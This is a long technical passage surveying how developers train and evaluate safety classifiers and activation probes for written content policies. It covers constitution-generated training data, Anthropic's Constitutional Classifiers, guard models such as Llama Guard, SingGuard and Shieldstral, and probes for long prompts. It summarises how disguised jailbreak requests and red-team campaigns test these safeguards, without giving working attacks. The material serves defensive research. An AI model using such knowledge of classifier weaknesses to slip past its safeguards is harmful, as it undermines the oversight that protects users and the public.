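Checkervarty's harm labels mark replies that damage someone's physical, psychological or financial wellbeing, and Checkervarty kept only examples on which two LLM judgements agreed. These labels are close to a general concept of harm, and none of Checkervarty's other concepts is a developer's policy either. The half-gain size of 22 therefore measures how quickly a probe learns to detect ordinary harm, and gives little information about cases where a policy departs from it.

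A policy with many unrelated clauses may behave more like the instruction concept. Anthropic's example constitution restricts producing chemical weapons, evading export controls and teaching the model a cipher, and examples of one may teach a probe very little about the others. Even a policy on one subject can contain several rules. Alfano and colleagues built their cybersecurity dataset technique by technique. Their scheme always counts writing a patch as harmless and deploying a worm as harmful, but counts scanning a network as harmful only if the purpose is malicious. They trained on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, though the minimum needed could be far lower.

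A probe for a boundary drawn by an institution can still work on new topics if the model has learned that boundary as a single idea. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes probes for subjects politically sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang. Probes trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth were right 95% of the time on GLM-4 and every time on its reasoning-trained relative, GLM-Z1. The evidence is thin, since each test used between two and eight prompts and the results come from the best-scoring layer. A model's training text also probably covers a developer's own rules much less than it covers Chinese censorship.

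A developer who measures T for a real policy should include harmful but permitted requests among the negative examples, which would lower T and give a more realistic estimate of how many examples are needed. If the negatives are all everyday chat, a probe that has learned only harm in general will transfer almost perfectly between the restricted kinds. T will be close to 1, and the rule will give an estimate of only a few dozen examples. For the chemical-weapons policy, that probe would still flag requests for ransomware, which the policy permits.

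## Training data written from a constitution

Developers can stop a chemical-weapons classifier from flagging ransomware by adding ransomware requests, labeled as permitted, to its training data. Sharma and colleagues do this by having an LLM write examples from both the permitted and restricted lists in the constitution. Developers who use this method train on at least tens of thousands of synthetic examples, while Checkervarty's probes needed only a few dozen examples to detect ordinary harm.

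### From rules to training examples

An ordinary assistant would refuse to write much of the restricted data, so Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, which follows harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. The model writes queries for every category in the constitution, then writes a harmful and a harmless reply to each query. The two replies share a topic, so a classifier can't use topic to tell them apart. Another LLM then removes refusals. Otherwise, a refusal to explain nerve-agent production could be labelled as restricted, and the classifier might learn to flag refusals.

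The developers then vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, adding different system prompts, putting them into known jailbreak formats, and combining these changes. Each variation should keep the original meaning, so it keeps the original label. A single query can therefore produce many training examples without another labelling decision, though they still amount to one independent case. Finally, the developers add ordinary harmless text, which they collected from contractors rather than users.

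Sharma and colleagues train one classifier to read inputs and another to read outputs. The input classifier receives the conversation inside a prompt that summarises the policy and asks for a verdict, and fine-tuning teaches it to predict the right verdict as its next words. Because the prompt includes the policy summary, the classifier doesn't have to learn the whole policy from examples, as a traditional fine-tuned classifier does. This format worked better than adding a new output layer that produces a score. They suggest that it makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining, avoids fitting new weights from scratch, and describes the task to the model. But they use a scoring layer for the output classifier, because that makes it easy to score a reply token by token and stop it partway through.

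The researchers set the thresholds using WildChat and OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that look harmful enough to provoke mistaken refusals. They looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding at most half a percentage point to refusals on WildChat's multi-turn conversations. The limits for single-turn WildChat queries and for OR-Bench were looser, at 5%.

Classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the share of held-out attacks blocked on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 14% to 95%. They did better than every prompted classifier in the comparison, including one with 32 examples. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

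The 5,681 held-out attacks used variations that were absent from the training data, but all of them targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons. They are therefore a good test of whether the classifiers recognise a restricted request when it is disguised in a new way, but a much weaker test of whether the classifiers have learned exactly which requests the policy restricts.

### More data, larger models and more variations

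Sharma and colleagues also changed the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of variations one at a time. In each case they measured the share of attacks detected while holding false positives to fixed limits.

Training Claude 3.5 Haiku on larger subsets of the data improved detection substantially. Fine-tuning larger models also improved it substantially, in an experiment that used the same training data for each of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series. Larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar variations. The experiments never varied data and model size together, so they don't show how much extra data a smaller model would need to match a larger one.

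In the third experiment, Sharma and colleagues kept the amount of text at a quarter of the full training set and increased the number of variations. Detection generally improved, which suggests that variety helps even without more text.

Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. One likely reason is that a new way of disguising a question doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of answer. The disguises in the held-out set also tended to make the guarded model's replies worse, and Sharma and colleagues think this made the replies look more suspicious.

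Their data curve gives training-set sizes as fractions of the full set, so a developer can't read a number of examples from it. Alfano and colleagues give absolute numbers for their cybersecurity probe, which they trained on between 10 and 1,041,072 labelled chunks of conversation. They measured the area under the ROC curve only for false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's score kept rising up to the largest training set, with no clear plateau.

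The million chunks come from 52,387 conversations, about 20 from each, so the number of independent cases is much closer to 50,000. The probes trained on 10,000 chunks or fewer also relied on labels outside their training sets, because Alfano and colleagues used 1,597 labelled validation conversations to decide which version of each probe to keep. They warn that this choice matters most with little training data, because further training can make such a probe worse.

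The benefit of more data also depends on the type of probe. With 10,000 chunks of data, the recurrent probe, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, did about as well as one that scores each token separately. With more data, the recurrent probe was better at locating the harmful parts of a conversation.

The source of the data can matter more than its quantity. Alfano and colleagues compared about 325,000 chunks from their automated attack campaign with a mixture of about 316,000 chunks from the campaign, real deployments and outside vendors. The mixture raised the recurrent probe's score on deployment and vendor conversations from 0.698 to 0.836, and lowered its score on campaign conversations only from 0.937 to 0.930. More campaign conversations alone might never have produced that gain, just as more synthetic data did not raise the performance of Checkervarty's probes.

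### What the permitted list adds

Every training set needs examples of permitted content, but a developer could take them all from ordinary text and leave the list of permitted content out of the constitution. Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the examples written from that list while keeping the pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the examples from the list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%.

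Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks by letting the developer set a lower threshold. Suppose a classifier trained without examples of permitted chemistry gives most attacks a score of about 0.8 and some school experiments 0.85. To avoid flagging the experiments, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.85, which lets most of the attacks through. If adding examples of permitted chemistry lowers the experiments' scores to 0.3, a threshold of 0.6 catches those attacks without flagging the experiments.

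Sharma and colleagues then removed one part of the permitted list at a time: harmless chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, and harmless requests unrelated to chemistry. Removing any one part made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single part mattered most for both.

Harmful requests unrelated to chemistry belong to the disagreement region because they are harmful in the ordinary sense but the policy permits them. The experiment shows that training on examples from this region helps, but it doesn't show how many are enough or measure how often the finished classifier flags a ransomware request. WildChat contains few ransomware requests, so a classifier could meet its false-positive limit there and still wrongly flag most of them.

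A developer can add to the list after training a first classifier. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless topics that a classifier wrongly flagged, added them to the permitted list, generated new examples and retrained, which reduced false positives. This method is a form of active learning in which the developer chooses a category to add and an LLM writes the examples.

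### Why doubtful labels near the policy line do damage

Examples close to the policy line should be most useful, but only if their labels are right. Sharma and colleagues left automatically written attacks out of their chemical-weapons data because the harmless questions that came with them made the data noisier. Those questions included what sarin is and whether international law bans chemical weapons.

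Synthetic examples can be mislabeled because their labels come from the request used to generate them. If a developer asks an LLM for a harmless conversation about sarin, the result is labeled "permitted" even if it drifts into how people produce sarin. The same request about gardening almost always produces a correctly labeled conversation.

The restricted examples had errors too. Many of the attacks that an LLM had judged successful had not obtained an answer to the harmful question. Training on them as restricted examples made the classifiers flag too many harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each answer with one from a helpful-only model and kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped enough with it.

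A simple calculation shows how quickly errors make a label less useful. Suppose a learner is choosing between two rules that disagree about an example, and a share e of labels are wrong. A label favours the rule it matches by (1 − e)/e to 1, but it matches the wrong rule with probability e. On a logarithmic scale, the average evidence for the right rule is:

(1 − 2e) · ln((1 − e)/e)

If 10% of labels are wrong, this value is 1.76. If 40% are wrong, it is 0.081, so about 22 of these labels are as useful as one label from the 10% case. If 50% are wrong, the labels are useless.

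Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the errors are random and that the learning algorithm is given their rate. Standard training treats every label as correct. If an LLM consistently writes slightly too much detail in its "permitted" conversations about sarin, more examples will only reinforce the classifier's wrong boundary.

The automated attacks and their harmless counterparts usually made up less than 2% of the training data when Sharma and colleagues used them, so a few poorly placed examples may be enough to make a classifier worse. However, the same kind of data improved the classifiers in an earlier system, which enforced a different policy covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. The value of this data probably depends on how clearly the policy settles the cases that the LLM writes.

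*HaloGuard 1.0* uses cases near the line on a much larger scale. About 603,000 of its 1.26 million training and test prompts (48%) are harmless but close to a specific rule. For each type of harm, the constitution lists the legitimate uses that people are most likely to confuse with it, such as fire investigation for arson. An LLM writes each harmful prompt together with a harmless counterpart in the same style and with similar vocabulary. Its instructions distinguish an investigator's or a victim's point of view from a perpetrator's. This makes the difference between the two labels much clearer than a general request for something harmless about arson would.

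The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, the highest among the open guard models in its comparison. That score reflects the whole method, not just the pairs. The dataset is large, but the constitution has 2,940 subcategories, so there are only about 430 prompts for each, and these have to cover 46 languages and many styles of request.

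A developer can also reduce doubtful labels by writing more detailed rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate constitution for each category of content. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long, and each rule resolves a borderline case that the other rules don't. The LLM that assigns the labels reads the whole constitution for every conversation.

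Alfano and colleagues let their LLM judge leave a chunk unlabelled. The judge works through a fixed series of questions about the policy and can follow both branches when an answer is uncertain. It assigns a label only if every branch it reaches gives the same verdict. In the test data, fewer than one chunk in a thousand went unlabelled, so this excluded very few borderline cases. But it can't catch mistakes that the judge makes confidently. In conversations that were harmful overall, the researchers looked at chunks that the probe had flagged and the judge had labelled harmless, and many appeared to be harmful.

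### Probes trained on the same data

A developer can use data written from a constitution to train any kind of classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several kinds on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, an early version of the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used. Half of the prompts were requests for information about biological weapons and half were harmless.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned separate classifiers from smaller models that took 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the main model. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including some from people who had tried to get past other classifiers. The researchers measured performance with log-space AUROC, which emphasises low false-positive rates. The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its model details confidential.

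| Method | Extra compute, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average token | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe on each token | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% classifier |

The first two probes differ only in how they score a prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained both on activations averaged over all the tokens. In use, the first probe also scores an average, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt barely changes the score. The second scores each token separately and keeps a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest score. If the average starts at zero and three tokens in a row score 0.9, it rises to 0.45, 0.68 and then 0.79. The probe reports the highest value the average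 reaches, however much harmless text surrounds the dangerous passage. This change moved the probe from below the smallest classifier to above the 2% one with no extra labels.

The third probe reads the last token of an added question about whether the text contains harmful biological information. This is much like the method Tillman and Mossing used on GPT-4o. The probe performed about as well as the per-token probe but took more compute to run.

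Retraining the last layer worked better than any of the probes. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement. All the methods used the full 70,000 prompts, so the experiment can't show which would work best with only a few hundred examples.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes the next version of Anthropic's system, which uses a linear probe on activations from every layer of the model. The probe evaluates whole exchanges and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained it on about 25% of their dataset because further examples did not improve it.

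That result is a fraction, so it doesn't give a minimum number of examples. It also doesn't prove that the probe had nothing more to learn. On a test set of about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, about 1.4% of attacks, or only about 100 exchanges, succeeded against the finished probe. A further fall to 1.3% would be within the random error of the measurement.

Soft labels didn't make a noticeable difference either. The researchers fine-tuned a classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 and trained the probe on its scores, but the yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data worked about as well. With so many examples, a probe may be able to learn from yes-or-no labels alone how close different cases are to the policy's boundary. Soft labels could still help when examples are scarce, but this experiment didn't test that.

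The probe worked best when it used all the layers and worse when it used fewer. Smoothing the scores over 16 tokens also helped, because otherwise one misleading token can stop an entire reply. For example, if one token has a score of 8 before the sigmoid and its 15 neighbours each have −2, the average is about −1.4, which is well on the harmless side.

The third choice was a weighted loss. A label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can open with perfectly harmless text. Ordinary training penalises the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each token t by

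wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where z is the smoothed total before the sigmoid, the sum runs over all the tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high totals. They set τ to 1.

Suppose an exchange has three tokens, with totals of −3, −2 and 4. If the exchange is harmful, the probe has done well, because the totals are low at the start and high at the end. An unweighted average still gives a penalty of 1.73, mostly from the first two tokens. The weighted penalty is only 0.03, because the third token gets more than 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmless, the high total is a false alarm, and weighting raises the penalty from 1.40 to 4.00. Weighting therefore lets the probe learn from one label per exchange, without anyone marking where the harm begins. Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

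With every classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe did better than a small fine-tuned classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores gave better results than either alone.

Anthropic's production system takes a weighted average of the two scores, but only for exchanges that the probe marks as suspicious. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

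Some of the 500 may be real violations, so the false-positive rate could be below 0.05%. Two of Anthropic's earlier systems flagged less traffic, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed about 40 and 8 times as much computation, respectively. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to compute when it guards Claude Opus 4.

People trying to defeat a classifier test it harder than any fixed dataset does. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts against the production system, they found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours against Sharma and colleagues' first prototype, no one found a method that worked on all ten of its questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it much easier to defend. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not run this kind of test on their probes.

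### Tens of examples or tens of thousands

The small and large numbers come from different tasks. Checkervarty's harm probes reached half their gain with about 22 examples, but the test conversations were mostly undisguised and performance was measured by AUROC. Anthropic's classifiers have to recognise deliberately disguised requests while flagging almost no ordinary traffic.

Disguises multiply the kinds of conversation the training data may have to cover. Suppose a policy has 20 restricted topics, and requests can come in 10 languages and 15 disguises. That makes 3,000 combinations. If 10 examples give half of the gain on one combination, getting half of the gain on all of them could take anywhere from 10 examples, if everything the classifier learns transfers to the others, to 30,000, if nothing does.

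Very low false-positive rates require more examples because uncommon kinds of permitted content start to matter. If one permitted exchange in a thousand asks about pesticide safety and the classifier flags all of them, those exchanges alone would use up a false-positive allowance of 0.1%. A random sample of 80 permitted exchanges has an 8% chance of including one, while a sample of 35,000 would contain about 35.

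Experiments support parts of this explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that more data and more variations both improved detection of disguised requests at fixed false-positive limits. When Alfano and colleagues scored their probe at low false-positive rates, it was still improving at a million chunks.

Another of Alfano and colleagues' results suggests that probes don't always need adversarial training examples. They trained one probe on direct requests and another on adversarial ones, then tested both on adversarial requests. The first scored 0.910 and the second 0.917. But both training sets had at least 149,000 chunks and came from the same attack campaign, so a few dozen direct requests might not transfer nearly as well.

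We can therefore only infer how much of the extra data goes towards catching disguised requests and how much towards reducing false alarms. To measure this, researchers would need to train the same classifier on sets ranging from a few dozen examples to tens of thousands, and test each version on both plain and disguised requests at lenient and strict thresholds. Sharma and colleagues' data curve combines disguised requests with strict thresholds, so it can't separate the two effects.

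The size of a developer's dataset is also a poor guide to how many examples the classifier needs. Once the constitution and the prompts exist, another thousand synthetic examples cost very little, so developers have little reason to look for the minimum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had about four times as much data as their probe could use.

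## Giving the policy as instructions or a few examples

A developer with a written constitution could put the policy in a prompt instead of building a training set. The classifier would then need no labelled examples of that policy, although the model behind it may have trained on millions of labels from other policies.

### Early results from Llama Guard

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a guard model that had already learned a different policy. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 10,500 labelled pairs of a prompt and a reply. Each training example came with a list of harm categories, and the model had to decide whether the text fell into any of them. The researchers sometimes removed the category that a harmful text violated and changed its label to "safe", to teach the model to follow the list.

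Llama Guard was then tested on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own moderation policy. The metric was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when precision stays high as recall rises, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, and 0.872 when it was also given two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856.

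Llama Guard reached most of this score without adaptation, presumably because the two policies agree about most of the prompts. Adding the descriptions raised the score by only 0.010, which could be chance in a test of this size. Adding the examples raised it by another 0.025. Some of the examples were harmless prompts that looked like violations, and a short description of a category does little to rule these out.

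Llama Guard also needed fewer labels than plain Llama 2 7B to learn a new policy by fine-tuning. With 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, the collection of real prompts, it did about as well as Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on all of it. Llama Guard's earlier training had used 10,500 other labels, but a developer who downloads the model doesn't have to collect those.

### Guard models trained on many policies

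A guard model trained on one set of rules can memorise them and ignore the prompt. *Shieldstral* and *SingGuard*, both published in mid-2026, describe ways to prevent this by labelling the same content differently under different rules.

Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and answers one yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it promotes violence. The training set has about 54.1 million examples. The developers converted some 45.2 million texts from public datasets to this question format, and another 4.5 million examples include images. An LLM wrote the other 4.4 million by changing harmless texts so that they violate one category but not a neighbouring one. Each of these texts therefore has one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no".

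Shieldstral's developers tested it on unfamiliar rules by drawing up 52 categories whose names and boundaries differed from those in training. The model had to distinguish each category from a closely related one, such as physical violence from kidnapping. Its F1 was 91.3, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times as large and reasons before it answers.

These F1 scores overstate how well the classifiers work, because on a validation set built the same way, about 62% of the examples were violations, and a classifier that flagged everything would score about 77. A version of Shieldstral trained only on public data scored 61.1 because it missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated examples raised the score to 84.4, but this version wrongly flagged about half of the texts from neighbouring categories. The developers then blended its weights with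 those of the public-data version and a general chat model. This cut the false alarms to about one in eight and raised the score to 88.7.

Shieldstral's test covers only one way a policy can differ from a general definition of harm, which is by restricting some harmful topics and permitting others. It includes no exemptions and no harmless content that the policy restricts.

SingGuard's developers tested both. They trained the model on roughly 2.5 million texts and 600,000 examples with images, including content relabelled to fit an edited rule. Their test of changed rules has 2,000 cases, split equally into four groups by the content's label under SingGuard's default policy and its label under the rules in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for SingGuard when it reasons before answering, and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

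| Default label | Label under the prompt's rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52% | 76% |
| Safe | Safe | 94% | 92% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 74% | 72% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38% | 57% |
| All cases | | 65% | 74% |

If we treat the default policy as the general harm concept, the third and fourth groups are the disagreement region. SingGuard's accuracy is about 65% in those two groups, where guessing would get 50%, and 84% in the other two. It enforces new restrictions much better than Qwen3-VL-8B but handles newly permitted content no better. Qwen3-VL-8B does well whenever the right answer is "safe", so it may simply flag too little content.

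A developer using SingGuard doesn't have to label any examples for a new rule. But even after training on about three million examples, the model misses 43% of the content that a new rule restricts but that is safe by default.

### Learning a new rule from five examples

A developer who already has a classifier for some rules can also adapt it to a new one with a few examples. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried this on Wikipedia comments labelled under five rules, covering toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity-based hate. They trained Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model on four of the rules and then gave it five random examples of the fifth. They repeated this with each rule as the new one.

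| Method | AUROC on the new rule |
|---|---|
| No examples of the new rule | 0.69–0.78 |
| Five examples, fine-tuning all the weights | 0.70–0.77 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.72–0.79 |
| Five examples, prompt tuning | 0.74–0.82 |
| Five examples and 100 similar old ones, prompt tuning | 0.86–0.92 |

Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short series of vectors that the model takes as input along with the text. The vectors contain about 50,000 numbers, so training them is less likely to overfit a handful of examples than training the model's 62 billion weights. Balashankar and colleagues write that no method improved on the starting point with only five examples, but their toxicity results show modest gains for several methods.

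The largest gain came from adding 100 examples of the old rules that resembled the five new ones. In a second task, judging whether actions are morally acceptable, adding 100 similar old examples raised F1 from 17–31 to 36–38, while adding 100 random ones made little difference.

This method works when similar content has the same label under the old and new rules. That is often true of these comments, since an obscene comment is usually toxic as well. But a developer's policy may label similar content differently from the old rules. If a new rule exempts violent fiction, the old examples closest to a violent story will be other violent texts labelled as restricted, and adding 100 of them would teach the classifier to ignore the exemption.

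More recent guard models can take on a new rule without further training. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave an image classifier written definitions of eight new categories, including gambling and cults, along with four examples described in words. The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-4o and much better than two older guard models. Its performance peaked at four examples and fell with more. A 2-billion-parameter version adapted poorly because it kept applying the categories from its training.

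GPT-4o performed about the same with ten examples as with none. Xu and colleagues had written the examples from the category definitions, so they probably gave a capable model little information beyond those definitions. Examples may help such a model more if they record decisions it could not have worked out from the definition.

### Looking up past decisions

Real labelled decisions did help GPT-4o in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took only 16 images for each of the 11 policies in UnsafeBench, a labelled image collection, or 176 in all. For each image, a model wrote a caption, a verdict and a reason. If the verdict matched the human label, the researchers stored the whole record as a precedent. If it didn't, the model criticised and rewrote its caption and tried again.

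For each new image, the system finds the most similar precedent and adds that precedent's policy and reasoning to the prompt. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.584 with written definitions of all 11 policies and 0.726 with precedents.

The gains were largest for policies that have little to do with ordinary harm. F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.74 for public and personal health and from 0.29 to 0.66 for spam. For sexual content, it fell from 0.79 to 0.77. We would expect this if the model already recognizes sexual images well but has to be shown how a particular policy treats health claims and spam.

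Precedents helped partly because the models had to work out which of the 11 policies an image might violate, and a similar precedent points to the right one. When Yang and colleagues tested one policy at a time, precedents raised GPT-4o's F1 only from 0.712 to 0.771, so more than half of the original gain seems to come from finding the relevant policy.

They also ran a test much like Balashankar and colleagues'. They trained LLaVA, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on ten policies with 160 images each, then gave it 16 images for the eleventh. After ordinary fine-tuning, it caught 36% of violations of the new policy. With precedents, it caught 65%, although its precision fell from 78% to 67%. F1 rose from 0.492 to 0.659.

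A developer can update a precedent database by adding or deleting decisions, without retraining anything. But a search can return a similar case that the policy treats differently. For example, a history student's question about mustard gas might retrieve a refused request for the recipe. Storing the reason with each verdict should help, since the model can check whether the reason applies. When Yang and colleagues left out the reason, F1 fell by about 0.02. Using a precedent only when it was similar enough worked better than always using the closest one.

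### When training beats prompting

Anthropic compared its constitution-trained classifiers for chemical weapons with three prompted classifiers. One received only instructions, another reasoned step by step before classifying, and the third received 32 examples from the training data. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the trained classifiers used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trained classifiers still blocked more of the disguised requests, refused fewer of the ordinary ones and used less compute.

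This is good evidence that training helps against disguised attacks, but weaker evidence that it teaches the policy better than a prompt does. The training data included a wider range of disguises than 32 examples can cover. The trained input classifier also had a summary of the policy in its prompt, so the comparison was partly between prompting alone and prompting with training added.

Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Far fewer labels might be enough.

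Results on ToxicChat suggest that putting the policy in a model's prompt sometimes works better than training a probe on a few thousand labels. With the policy in its prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has an F1 of 79.9, four points above the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes, all trained on ToxicChat's labels, scored between 73.5 and 84.5, depending on how they combined tokens and layers. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate experiments.

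Yang and colleagues' results for LLaVA are easier to interpret because the model stays the same:

| Method | Labelled images | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Written definitions | 0 | 0.552 |
| Retrieved precedents | 176 | 0.613 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 176 | 0.622 |
| Fine-tuning on precedents, with retrieval | 176 | 0.688 |

Fine-tuning on 176 images beat the written definitions but was hardly better than looking up precedents from the same images. Combining fine-tuning with looking up precedents worked best. With 640 images per policy, or about 7,000 in all, the combination also beat the much larger GPT-4 and Claude 3.

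McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes interactions overtook a prompted Llama 3.3 70B with at most a few hundred target examples, but the probes had already been trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples. Across these results, the number of labels a trained probe or classifier needs to overtake a prompted model ranges from under two hundred to tens of thousands. No one appears to have published a figure for text under a single developer's policy.

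A single figure for the number of labels needed to match a prompted model would not apply widely. Training takes more labels when the prompted model is stronger. It may take fewer when requests are heavily disguised, if the training data include similar disguises. A guard model that has already learned other policies will usually need fewer labels than a new linear probe.

### Can a written policy replace labels?

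There is a good argument that a clear policy should make training labels unnecessary. When an LLM writes labeled examples from a constitution, all the information the labels contain about the policy comes from the text and the LLM's interpretation of it, so in principle the same LLM could apply the text directly.

One sentence of a written policy can also replace many labeled examples. The chemical-weapons constitution lists counterfeiting as permitted, which covers every ordinary counterfeiting request, whereas a probe has to infer that exemption from examples. OpenAI reports that its policy-reading models work especially well when harms change quickly or when developers have too few samples to train a classifier for each risk.

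However, the policy text often doesn't settle borderline cases. Two careful readers of the chemical-weapons constitution could disagree about whether it permits a pharmacology student's essay on nerve agents. Someone at the company has to decide, and that decision adds information that no model could have inferred from the text. OpenAI says that defining harmful content is one of the biggest challenges for developers who use these classifiers.

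The developer can record such a decision as a label, a precedent or a new sentence in the policy. A new sentence will usually cover the most cases, but the developer can write one only if they can explain what those cases have in common. Labels are better when a reviewer can tell that one essay is too detailed and another is not, but can't state the rule.

Developers also need labels to find gaps in the draft policy. They can ask two people to apply it to the same borderline conversations, then rewrite the policy where the answers differ. Developers who prompt a model still need thousands of labels to check a strict false-positive rate.

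The other objection to prompting is the amount of computation it takes. SingGuard takes 7.28 seconds per example when it reasons and 0.43 seconds when it answers directly. If each machine handled one conversation at a time, screening a million conversations a day would take about 84 machines with reasoning and five without it. But a developer can avoid most of the extra computation with very little loss of accuracy by using a hybrid mode, which reasons only when the first answer is uncertain. This mode takes 0.67 seconds on average and was right on 73.8% of the changed-rule cases, compared with 74.2% when the model always reasoned.

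A developer can also use a prompted model to label a training set. At the rate in Hakimi and colleagues' study, about a tenth of a cent per verdict, screening a million conversations every day costs roughly $1,000 a day. Labelling 10,000 conversations once costs about $10, and a small classifier or probe trained on them can then screen the traffic much more cheaply. The classifier or probe would learn the prompted model's consistent mistakes, so the developer should use any human labels on the borderline cases where the policy's wording is least clear.

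## Errors that remain after the learning curve flattens

A learning curve flattens when more examples of the same sort no longer improve the classifier, but the classifier may still not have learned exactly which conversations the policy restricts. Suppose it catches 90% of restricted conversations after training on 2,000 examples, and still catches 90% after 4,000. The missed 10% might be borderline cases scattered across every clause, or they might be all the attempts to evade export controls, in which case the classifier hasn't learned that clause at all.

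A curve can flatten because the training data lack some kinds of traffic, because the classifier is too weak to learn the distinction, or because the labels are wrong or inconsistent. A developer can test for each cause by trying its remedy: adding examples of a new kind, training a larger model on the same examples, or having careful reviewers relabel a sample. It's best to try these one at a time, since a gain after changing both the data and the model could have come from either.

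### Missing kinds of traffic

If a developer splits one collection of conversations into training and test sets, a kind of conversation missing from one will probably be missing from the other, and the test score won't reveal the gap. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on material that differed from the training data. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The test material included long prompts that surround a request with code, and the harmless prompts of this kind average more than 900,000 tokens.

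The overall error in this table is a weighted average over nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
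| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Using the highest token score catches the long attacks but can raise many false alarms, because one misjudged token in a prompt of 900,000 can be enough to flag it. One probe of this type flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging the scores over ten-token windows before taking the highest avoided most of these errors, presumably because one odd token then counts for less.

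Training on long prompts and using the window probe each fixed the problem, so a developer can choose between them on cost. The long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations for up to a million tokens per prompt don't fit in the chips' memory. The window probe avoids this and costs almost the same to run as a linear probe, but researchers first had to find its design. Kramár and colleagues also automated the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program. After about 2,500 designs, it produced one with an overall error of 2.5%. The search used some long prompts to compare designs but not to train them.

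Both remedies still missed many attacks spread over several turns. The window probe missed 26% of these and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29%, while prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues had cut their multi-turn data heavily to balance the training mixture, so the obvious test is to train on more of it.

A developer who can't find or afford the missing data can pass uncertain cases to a stronger classifier. When the window probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

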